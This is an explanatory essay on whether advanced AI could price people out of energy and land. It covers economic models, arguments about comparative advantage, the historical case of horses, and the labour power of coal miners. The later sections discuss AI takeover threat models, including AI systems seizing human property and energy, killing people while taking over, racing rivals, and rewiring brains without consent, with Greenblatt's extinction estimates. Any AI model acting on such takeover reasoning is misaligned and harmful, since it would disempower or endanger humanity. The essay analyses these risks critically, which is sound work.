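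Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α)

Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work that each person or machine does. The share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed factor is α. If a person needs sₕ units of output to keep going and a machine needs sₘ, the economy can support more people with machines than without them when:

(1 − α) × Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

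The condition is that the first machine must add more output than it absorbs. The factor (1 − α) appears because the land is already full of workers, so one more worker adds less than the average.

Suppose that α is one half, that a person and a machine each need 1 unit of output a year, and that the country supports 1 million people without machines. A machine that does 1.5 times a person's work adds 0.75 units and uses 1, so every machine displaces people. A machine that does four times a person's work also uses 1 unit but at first adds 2. The country can then support up to 1.33 million people, alongside 0.67 million machines. At the other end of the frontier, it supports 4 million machines and no people, and produces twice as much as it does with 1.33 million people. Korinek uses this machine-only economy, in which machines produce for one another, to reject the common belief that an economy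 needs human customers.

In this example, when the country supports as many people as it can, one person's work adds only a quarter of the one unit that person needs. The rest comes from *rent*, income from owning something scarce beyond what is needed to keep it in use. Before the machines arrived, work and rent each covered half. The machines halve wages, but the population can still grow by a third because people own the land and the total rent from it has doubled. If the machines, or firms acting for them, owned the land, people would have only their wages, a quarter of what they need to survive.

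In the best case for people, Korinek describes the machines as "emancipated but broke", because they earn exactly their upkeep and own nothing. Any movement along the frontier from there changes who controls the fixed factor. This could happen by force, or within the law if machines are more productive or more patient. An investor that never retires and saves nearly all its income will eventually buy out families who spend most of theirs.

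In the general version of the model, machine productivity keeps growing, and human wages and population fall toward zero unless people keep all the ownership, AI has no use for any of the inputs in fixed supply that go into people's goods, or people's work remains essential to something AI cannot do without. If the supply of energy is fixed, the second condition fails, because AI and the production of people's goods both need energy.

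Korinek's model is Malthusian, meaning that population grows until everyone is at subsistence. People in rich countries have had fewer children as they grew richer, so the model's prediction that good machines would lead to more people is doubtful. Its bleaker prediction requires a weaker assumption about population, that people cannot survive without enough food and energy. The most doubtful assumption behind that prediction is that the supply of energy is fixed.

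### What comparative advantage protects

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He made the argument in 2024 and restated it in 2026, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, after many readers had mistaken this possibility for a prediction. His argument rests on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even one who is better at everything. The opportunity cost of a task is the value of what the producer gives up to do it.

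In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing capacity can do either $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of medical work. Using the capacity for medicine would lose $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the person keeps the medical job.

This works only if something limits AI without limiting people. Smith suggests computing capacity, which will always be finite and which human brains don't use. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. Smith accepts that if firms could turn any amount of energy into more AI, starving people to do so might become profitable. His 2026 introduction focuses on this risk, and in it he says the economic danger is less that AI will take jobs than that it will take the land and energy. He points to milder precedents. Farms use most of the Colorado River's water,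 which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not what the job pays. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that as computing capacity grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much as the AI, so replacing her for an hour takes a fifth of an hour of the AI's time. While an hour of the AI's time could earn $2,000 elsewhere, replacing her costs $400, and her job is safe. If firms build so much more capacity that the best remaining use of that hour earns $100, replacing her costs $20, and she can't charge more than that for an hour's work.

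Smith replies that more AI also makes society richer, and that a richer society has more to spend on AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost keeps rising. He is right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero, but a wage can be well above zero and still be too low to live on. And if firms can keep adding computing capacity at a steady cost, competition will hold the price of that capacity near its cost however rich everyone becomes. His better argument is that chips are very hard to make, and he cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

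Whether people could earn enough to buy the energy they need depends heavily on the cost of hardware. If hardware became almost free, energy would be the only real cost of machine work. A machine that could do a person's job on 100 watts would use 200 kilowatt-hours over 2,000 working hours a year, so the person could earn no more than the price of that energy. The lowest estimate of the energy needed for a decent life is 15.3 gigajoules a year, or 4,250 kilowatt-hours. The person's wage would cover at most about 5 percent of that, and cheaper energy wouldn't help, because it would lower the wage in the same proportion as the cost of living. For wages to cover a decent life, the machine would have to draw more than about 2,100 watts, or the hardware would have to stay expensive.

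People might have plenty of work in such an economy, though it would not necessarily pay well. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing capacity would go to the tasks that hold back growth.

There are few estimates of how likely wages are to fall this far, and they are not firm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimate of a roughly 33 percent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 percent chance within a century. It attributes these odds to economic models, but a model can only show what follows from its assumptions, so the odds also depend on someone's judgment of how likely those assumptions are.

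### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but Europe now has about a tenth as many as it had in 1890. Smith points out that feed became cheaper over this time. But city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after horses became too valuable to use for them. Railways had at first created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations, so decades of rising demand did not guarantee that demand would last.

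One objection to the horse analogy is that engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly everything horses did, while AI's lead over people is uneven. AI may be a thousand times faster than a person at arithmetic but barely better at fixing a sink, which leaves people more room to specialise in work where its lead is small. But raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, far longer than building a machine or copying a program. Even where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, firms can keep adding machines until the person's wage falls to match the machines' cost.

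Another answer is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer with a tractor produces far more than a farmer with a plough. Every machine so far has made people more productive in this way because it needed somebody to run it. Advanced AI, by definition, could drive the tractor and manage the farm without a person.

The strongest answer is that people, unlike horses, own property and can influence governments. Horses owned nothing, and their keepers decided whether they were worth feeding. A person with a house, some land and a pension fund can live on rents and profits after her work loses its value. People who own nothing would have no such income. Here Smith relies partly on governments, and expects most of them to limit AI's energy use before their citizens starve.

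### Energy or hardware as the bottleneck

Korinek's 2018 model allows energy to be the fixed factor. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead treats power stations, chips, robots and factories as things people can make more of, and land, space, minerals and sunlight as fixed. Electricity then belongs in the row of the example where new supply costs $3, until suitable sites or materials run short. That could take a long time, because the sunlight reaching the ground carries thousands of times as much energy as people use.

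Korinek and Suh also show that a fixed factor can greatly reduce wages even if it earns a small share of income. In their model, firms gradually automate tasks in order of difficulty. Without a fixed factor, wages can rise forever, as long as enough tasks remain that only people can do. When they add a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of income, wages in their simulation peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than the machine that could replace her, although some tasks always remain for people. The fixed factor makes each additional machine less useful, so investors eventually stop adding them. Automation then outpaces investment, and workers are no longer scarce relative to machines, which is what had kept their wages high.

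Wages in this model settle at a constant level above zero, but it does not establish whether a person could live on them. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could rise without limit if AI automated research too, because better technology makes every input more productive. They expect both effects to operate but do not model them together.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware to be the bottleneck. In their framework, production needs physical equipment and instructions for running it, which can come from people or from AI. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, instructions become abundant once AI can do every essential task. The scarce input is then the equipment that carries them out, above all computing hardware and robots. The owners of that equipment end up with nearly all income, while the shares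 going to human work and AI software shrink toward zero.

Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, a share that has historically been fairly flat and may take a long time to grow. If it does, the owner of a robot factory would have far more leverage than the owner of a wind farm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out land and energy, so it could not have identified either as the bottleneck. It shows only that hardware would be scarcer than software or human work. The 5 percent figure is the only measurement in this part of the dispute, and it is evidence against the view that resource owners already dominate the economy. It is weaker evidence about an economy in which the number of machines grows while the amount of land stays fixed, because labour was scarce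 throughout the period it covers.

Resource owners could receive a large sum even if their share of income stayed small. If the economy grew tenfold and resources still earned 5 percent of all income, their owners would receive half of today's total world income. Divided equally, that would be enough to keep everyone alive without working, but if a few thousand people owned the resources, everyone else would get none of it.

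Both views may be right at different times. Hardware is likely to run short first, while chip factories and turbine makers struggle to keep up. Shortages of sites and minerals are likely to come later. PJM's rising capacity prices fit the early stage, since that grid mostly lacks equipment and connections, which people know how to build. But slow supply can harm poor people as much as fixed supply. If energy at $3 takes five years to arrive, a person with $30 a year and no savings still has to get through five years of prices as high as $20.

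### Two economies on one planet

In these models, people might lose their wages, but some humans usually still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues also consider what happens if AI systems start to manage their own earnings. Managers might give them this authority to stay competitive, or the systems might take it. The systems could act as legal persons, through people who sign for them, or outside the law.

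As long as such systems respect property, the result is what Growiec and colleagues call a dual human–AI economy. Both sides save and invest, but the AI side grows faster, so the human share of the world's capital shrinks toward zero, while the human economy itself may stay roughly as it was. Inequality among people might even fall. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the profits.

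A stagnant human economy might be tolerable beside a booming AI economy if the two never needed the same resources. But Growiec and colleagues warn that on a finite planet they could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. Sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property and take all the equipment, leaving people with whatever income the AI chose to give them, possibly none.

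The dual economy could fail people before that last step, seizure. People who own farmland or a power station, as in the third row of the example, would grow rich from selling to the AI economy. Their neighbours who own nothing would face the same prices with only a wage. Owners could also lose their protection by selling their assets. A family that sells the electricity from its solar panels every year stays protected, but if it sells the panels and the roof, even for a very good price, the money may buy less energy every year. Each sale can be sensible for the seller, but after enough of them people would own very little of the supply.

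The position of those without property is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. They think rising prices for energy and land could cause it, but the economy could also become so specialised in serving AI that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people depend on. A fertiliser plant or a local gas network might close after losing most of its customers, even if the remaining ones could afford today's price. People might also lose the ability to take part in economic decisions, because markets move too fast for them to follow.

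Kulveit and colleagues expect goods that take a lot of energy, land or material to become expensive first, and some necessities might later be impossible to buy. Goods that mostly take thinking would be cheap, so people could have superb entertainment and good new medicines but be unable to afford heating. This is conjecture, with no formal model behind it, but the direction of these price changes follows from AI making thinking abundant but not energy, land or material.

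### Selection among machines that copy themselves

People could lose out even if they owned everything and no AI system wanted anything for itself. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy with a fixed supply of electricity in which each firm runs one machine. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it. The software determines how the machine's output is split between copies of itself and goods for people.

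In the efficient economy, each machine makes one copy, which replaces it, and the rest of its output is for people. Suppose a small software error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies. After 100 generations it has 2.7 descendants, and after 1,000 generations about 21,000. If buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed, they pay nothing for the faulty ones. Firms then give those machines little electricity, and the fault dies out.

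If buyers can only estimate how many copies a machine makes, a slightly faulty machine usually looks normal, sells at the normal price and spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that with any estimate short of perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines use all the electricity to make more machines and humans consume nothing.

This is a different failure from being outbid. In the stable outcome, the price of electricity is also zero. People own all the electricity and all the firms, but they earn nothing from it because nobody is making anything they could buy. So owning 10 units would not help the people in the example.

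The proof assumes that the chance of a measurement error falls to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. Suppose instead that an estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies either way, and that every error in that range is equally likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gains 1 percent each generation, but its estimate falls outside the normal range 5 percent of the time. If buyers reject the copies whenever that happens, the fault dies out. Buyers in the model also judge each batch on a single reading, whereas real buyers could test machines repeatedly or trace their ancestry. The model also assumes that people never react as the shops empty. The result is therefore better evidence that automated production needs good inspection than that markets would end in catastrophe. It would matter most where machines build machines for many generations and nobody checks what they are for.

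### How the start would show up in data

No study has found that AI has priced people out of energy, and data centres still use too small a share of the world's electricity for this to have happened globally.

The best single measure of whether people are being outbid would resemble the one Sen used for Bengal, which was how much a day's pay buys. Statistical agencies could track how many hours a low-paid worker must work to buy a fixed quantity of electricity, heating, food and housing. They would have to publish the figures by region and income, because averages hide shortfalls among the people affected first. An ordinary price index might not show the problem, because falling entertainment prices can offset rising food prices and leave the total unchanged.

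Comparing the price of energy with the cost of new supply helps explain why energy is expensive. A price far above that cost for two or three years probably reflects delays in building. If the gap persists after builders have had time to respond, the owners of something in fixed supply are collecting economic rent, and the price of land with good sun, wind or grid connections should also be rising.

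Employment figures would be a poor warning that people were being outbid for energy, because wages can fall without job losses. In the simulated economy of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen people keep their jobs when AI enters the market, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. AI also makes their product cheaper, which reduces the loss for anyone who spends wages on that product but not for someone who has to buy energy.

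Ownership records matter as much as prices. Governments would need to know what share of power stations, farmland and mineral rights belongs to households and pension funds, what share belongs to AI-run firms, and whether those firms pay their profits to people or reinvest them. They would also need to separate the energy used by AI that serves people, such as a system that schedules food deliveries, from the energy used by AI that mainly serves other AI, which company accounts rarely do.

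In 2018 Korinek listed several trends he thought were consistent with the early rise of machines as economic agents. Programmers' pay and land prices in Silicon Valley were rising, labour's share of income was falling, and technology companies were saving more of their profits. These trends are weak evidence because each also has an ordinary explanation. Land prices, for instance, could also have risen because very few houses are built in Silicon Valley.

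Statisticians also could not use prices to detect the failure that Ely and Szentes describe, because electricity becomes free in it. They would have to measure physical quantities, such as how much food, fuel and clothing reaches households and how much of industry's output goes into building more machines.

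## Would AI that had taken control leave people enough energy to live?

If AI systems gained control of the world's energy and resources, by purchase or by seizure, and no person or government could take it back, people would live on whatever the AI left or gave them. The hopeful view is that it would leave them plenty, because space holds so much energy that an AI able to reach it would have no reason to take the Earth's. Nobody can test this view, but the physics is understood well enough to estimate roughly how much energy the AI would give up by sparing people.

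### The Earth's share of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth's distance, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a small disc of radius *R*, with an area of πR². The share of sunlight that hits the Earth is therefore:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R²/(4d²)

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the Earth intercepts:

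4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W

The Earth receives 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 9,000 times as much power as people use. Almost all sunlight misses the Earth, so an AI that could collect it would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to this argument in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's ability to afford $77 is no reason to expect him to give it to you, and that an AI's ability to spare the sunlight is likewise no reason to expect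 it to do so.

The comparison seems unfair in one way, since people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, and most of us think taking is worse than not giving. But an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to draw that distinction. Yudkowsky also says his point is a narrow one. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Similarly, the size of the Solar System shows that an AI would lose little by sparing people, but not that it would want to spare them.

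Comparative advantage doesn't make trading with people more profitable for the AI than taking their sunlight. To keep their sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

Leaving a gap would also take some engineering, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would not naturally stay lined up with it. The collectors would also turn sunlight into infrared heat, which plants can't grow on. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that he expected a Dyson sphere to freeze the Earth. The two of them later warned that the infrared could cook it, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds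 It, Everyone Dies*. The outcome would depend on where the collectors sent their heat.

### What people would need

Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. He argues from this that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to look after them, because a small part of the sunlight falling on the Earth would be enough. But the 800 gigawatts covers only the energy that bodies get from food, not the energy needed to grow it.

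Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, because crops turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food. A hectare of wheat that yields 3.5 tonnes a year produces about 49 gigajoules of food energy, an average of 0.16 watts per square metre, while the sunlight on the field averages perhaps 200 watts per square metre. Feeding one person entirely on this wheat takes around 650 square metres of field, which receive about 130 kilowatts of sunlight. For eight billion people that is roughly 1,000 terawatts, over a thousand times Yudkowsky's figure.

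| What the AI would leave for eight billion people | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The energy their bodies use | 0.8 | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| Energy for decent living with the best technology, at 485 watts each | 3.9 | 1 part in 100 trillion |
| Sunlight on enough wheat fields to feed them | about 1,000 | 1 part in 370 billion |
| All the sunlight the Earth now receives | 170,000 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

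The budgets in these rows are incomplete. People with 485 watts each would still need sunlight and a stable climate to grow crops, unless factories made their food. Even the last row is a tiny share of the Sun's output, so the larger figure for food barely weakens the claim that keeping people alive would take relatively little energy. That figure matters more for the kind of life they could expect. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could do it in sealed shelters with factory food, using a small fraction of the energy needed to leave them a living planet.

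### Could a slight concern for people be enough?

In his essay, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have two reasons to kill them, even if it had all of space to expand into. Living things contain energy it could use, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten it.

The energy in living things would give an AI little reason to destroy them. Burning all the plants and animals on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, a little over a day's worth of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. The Sun gives off that much in about 50 millionths of a second. Soares replies that an indifferent AI would take this energy as well as the Sun's, for the same reason that it would take the village's dam in the earlier example. But with so little to gain, even a very slight preference for leaving people alone would be enough for the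 AI to do so.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in the discussion under Soares's essay. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment and other causes. Christiano doubts that anyone understands the psychology of advanced AI well enough to be confident that it wouldn't care even this much about the civilisation that made it. Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better, much as people who wanted to protect nature might also redesign it so that wild animals didn't suffer.

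Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research develops Christiano's case in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He gives several reasons why an AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. It might also be cautious because it could not rule out that it was living in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for treating people well. Killing fewer people might also help it keep human allies while it was still taking control. These are odd reasons to rely on, and the first requires aliens who care about humans in particular. But if keeping people alive took less than a billionth of an AI's resources, a weak reason could be enough.

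A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you eat only peaches, rather than making one percent of your fruit apples. Suppose that sparing the Earth slows an AI's expansion enough that it loses one galaxy out of a billion. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it spares the Earth only if it values people more than one galaxy, however many others it has. If instead its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, losing a billionth of them lowers its satisfaction by about a billionth of a unit, and a very slight concern for people outweighs that.

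The hopeful argument therefore depends less on the size of space than on whether the AI's demand for resources falls as it acquires more. Greenblatt answered that caring about others can also work more like a rule about how to treat those who already exist. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on another inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. He thinks AI could easily acquire a similar restraint without much deliberate effort from its developers. His critics replied that he was generalising from one species. Language models learn from human writing, so there is some reason to expect them to pick up human restraint, but much less reason to think it would last in a system that had redesigned itself many times.

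Greenblatt also put numbers on his view. He guessed that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive with a probability of about 85 percent, and that a small motive would fail to protect them about 20 percent of the time:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

After some adjustments, he put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. Adding the chances that AI kills everyone while taking over, or because it wants people dead, brought the total to about 25 percent. He expected about half of all people to die. All these figures assume that AI takes over. Christiano likewise thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

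The numbers make it easier to see which step someone disagrees with, but they aren't based on data. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the earlier discussion, he first put the chance that AI would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent and later lowered it to about 20 percent. One reader who shared much of his reasoning put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent.

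### Slight concern of the wrong kind

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would benefit much from an AI that cared about them a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, they consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could count nematode worms as people and build a paradise mostly for them, or it could copy everyone's brain into a computer to save space. Its other preferences would also interfere, just as people who love wildlife would still like to get rid of mosquitoes.

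They offer these as examples, not predictions, and a list of ways to fail doesn't show that failure is likely. The list does count against the assumption that an AI with one percent of a kind person's concern for people would give them one percent of a good future. It is weaker evidence about whether people would have enough energy to live, because most of the AIs on it, though not the one that grants every wish, would keep people fed. Those AIs might still do so in ways that people would hate.

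### Expansion would begin on Earth

An AI would start on Earth, with the mines, factories and power stations that already exist, and would need many more of them before it could build much in space. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use the oceans as coolant for its computers. They argue that any delay would put more distant galaxies permanently out of its reach, because the universe is expanding. Christiano thinks rapid industrialisation that wrecks the climate is a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

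Part of that danger would remain even if every power station were free of carbon emissions. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, and the Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so the average is:

20 × 10¹² W ÷ 510 × 10¹² m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of extra heating from greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Waste heat is now negligible except in large cities. If energy use grew 25-fold, waste heat would reach 1 watt per square metre, over a third of the greenhouse figure.

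To estimate the resulting temperature, they balance the heat the Earth receives against the heat it radiates into space. For small increases, the balance works out as:

warming ≈ T × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S)

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (about 0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). Each watt of waste heat per square metre causes about 0.3 °C of warming. This estimate is probably too low, because for the United States and western Europe in 2100 the formula gives 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

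The table applies their model to larger amounts of energy, all from fuels or nuclear reactions. It shows how long growth would take at 30 percent a year, an assumption about what machines that build more machines might achieve, and at 2.4 percent, roughly the average of the past 75 years.

| Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Warming from waste heat | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2.4% growth |
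|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | – | – |
| 500 TW | 1 W | 0.3 °C | 12 | 136 |
| 2,000 TW | 4 W | 1.2 °C | 18 | 194 |
| 20,000 TW | 39 W | 11 °C | 26 | 291 |

At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is a problem for later centuries. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of 1 percent a year would make the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. At 30 percent, it would take about three decades. The growth rate is the weak point in this scenario, because no economy has sustained growth close to 30 percent, and shortages of materials or equipment could end it early.

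People and machines would most directly get in each other's way over waste heat on Earth. Industry could use about 1,700 terawatts here while keeping the warming from its waste heat below 1 °C. An AI that let the surface reach 100 °C could use roughly 220,000 terawatts, ignoring the heat that the extra water vapour would trap. Keeping the planet habitable would therefore limit an AI to less than a hundredth of the energy it could otherwise use here, a far larger sacrifice than giving up the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

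### Solar panels and the move to space

The limit is looser for solar energy. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, so all of it is new heat. A solar panel collects sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only where it is darker than what it covers.

A square metre of pale desert that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and reflects 30 percent of it absorbs 140 watts. A solar panel that reflects only 10 percent absorbs 180 watts, so it adds 40 watts of heat. If the panel turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, it produces 40 watts of electricity, or 1 watt for each watt of new heat. A nuclear power station releases about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Over dark ground, such as a forest, a solar panel may add no heat at all.

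Solar energy needs land instead. At 40 watts of electricity per square metre, 500 terawatts would take 12.5 million square kilometres of panels, an area larger than the Sahara, and real solar farms also need gaps between the rows. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines harvesting 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for a million watts per person. At 40 watts per square metre, even 5 percent would take more than all the land on Earth. The very efficient panels he has in mind might produce 100 watts per square metre, but they would still cover two-thirds of the land. An AI that ran on sunlight could therefore leave people nowhere to grow food, even if it kept the Earth cool.

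Both limits are reasons for machines to move off Earth. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's energy and capacity to shed heat. Computers in orbit could radiate their heat into space and send back designs for drugs or machines. Sending designs would add almost no heat to the Earth, but energy beamed down from orbit would warm it however people used that energy.

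In *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi thinks machines and people would end up in different places. He compares them to trees and grass. Trees shade out grass wherever both can grow, but grass grows alone on mountain slopes above the treeline. Sunlight in space is about seven times as strong as the average at the best sites on Earth, so machines would mostly be in space, though they would keep some deserts for solar panels. People would have the cloudier and colder regions, where panels work badly. They would also have few minerals left to mine, and Bardi expects their numbers and technology to decline.

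Bardi's treeline is a less secure limit than a real one. Trees can't grow above a certain altitude, but solar panels still produce electricity in cloudy countries, and people already build many of them there. As panels became cheaper, machines would find it worthwhile to cover land that once seemed to get too little sun. Sunlight is stronger in space, but machines would also have to take into account the resources needed to get there. Bardi's argument fits a later period, when industry in space can supply itself. It gives much less reason to expect that people would keep enough energy in the years when everything still has to come from Earth.

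The length of that dangerous period would depend on how soon machines could build in space. At 30 percent annual growth, they would reach the 1,700-terawatt limit after about 17 years. If they had moved most of their industry off the planet by then, keeping the Earth habitable would barely delay them. Without giving calculations, Christiano guessed that it would slow an AI down by about a month, and Greenblatt thought the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

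An AI racing against others might not accept even a month's delay. If machine industry doubled every month, a system that held back for a month to protect the climate would end up half the size of a rival that didn't. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all waited, but each might not wait unless the others did. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could win quickly. An AI might also be impatient for some other reason, though Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less to gain from taking over.

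### Extinction, an allotment or ownership

People could die out, live on an amount of energy that AI sets, or keep owning some of the supply. People who argue about whether AI would kill everyone tend to count the last two outcomes as survival without distinguishing between them.

Heat, or the loss of sunlight or farmland, could cause human extinction as a side effect of AI's other plans. Greenblatt's estimates of deaths also include some cases in which people's bodies stay alive, for example if AI rewired their brains without their consent so that they approved of it.

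People on an allotment might be comfortable, since an AI that controlled so much energy could give them a thousand times the 485 watts each needed for decent living. But they would have no say in the allotment, whereas the customers of a Lebanese generator owner can at least complain to the ministry or move to another street. If an AI fixed the total at 3.9 terawatts and the population grew by 1 percent a year, each person's share would fall to about 120 watts in 140 years, little more than a body uses. The AI could also change its plans and withdraw the allotment. If the chance of that were 1 percent each year, people would have only a 37 percent chance of still receiving it after a century.

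If somebody enforced it, ownership would give people something to bargain with, and they wouldn't have to persuade an AI to go on caring about them. But an AI that could overrule every court and army could cancel ownership as easily as it could cut an allotment, so human property would be safe only if the AI had a lasting reason to respect it. AI systems might have such a reason if they had bought most of the world's resources and still needed people to honour contracts with them. Greenblatt doesn't count that case as takeover if the AI largely keeps its side of the deals, so his estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction doesn't apply to it.

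## Would rulers who control AI and energy still need their people?

If AI followed people's orders, the danger would come from whoever gave them. Suppose a government, a company or a few individuals commanded advanced AI and also owned or ran most of the energy supply. How well everyone else lived would depend partly on what those in charge still needed from them. Rulers have long needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and for several decades they also needed a great many to dig coal.

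### Coal miners, oil workers and the vote

By 1900 an industrial country drew most of its energy from a few coalfields and moved it along a few railways and canals to ports, factories and power stations. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that this gave workers a new kind of political power. Miners worked underground in pairs, with little supervision, and made most decisions themselves. If they stopped work, everything that ran on steam soon shut down.

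Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. Strikes in Germany in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms, and the next year some 260,000 people struck in the mines of England and Wales. Miners, railwaymen and dockers later formed alliances that could cut off a country's energy supply. Mitchell thinks this threat helped persuade employers and politicians to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

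Oil needed fewer workers than coal. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, where managers can watch the workers, and pumps and pipelines do much of what railwaymen did for coal. Tankers can change course at sea, so a company facing a strike in one country could load its oil in another. In the 1940s a Lebanese official complained that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the city's oil terminal and refinery together. According to Mitchell, American planners used Marshall Plan money to move western Europe from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners. Europe's coal shortage after the war also gave them a simpler reason to make the change.

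The fuel may have mattered less than this account suggests. Mitchell denies that a fuel determines politics, and says that people have to build the connections that turn energy into political power. Coal often failed to bring democracy. The historian Victor Seow studied the huge Fushun mine in north-east China, which Japanese managers ran first, then Chinese Nationalists and then Communists. According to positions politics, the later managers readily kept the technocratic methods of the Japanese. In addition, France gave all men the vote in 1848 and the new German Empire did so in 1871, before the great coal strikes. The strikes therefore explain labour law and welfare better than they explain the vote.

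Oil workers had some power too. *Working for Oil*, edited by Atabaki, Bini and Ehsani, collects histories of their struggles on five continents. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down a pumping station on the country's main pipeline for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. Thirty years later, striking Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the Shah.

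Workers can lose leverage while doing the same work, as Britain's coal miners did. Their strike in early 1974 led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost. By the time they struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal at power stations and could burn more oil. Britain still used the miners' coal, but it could manage without them for longer than they could go without pay, and they gave in after a year.

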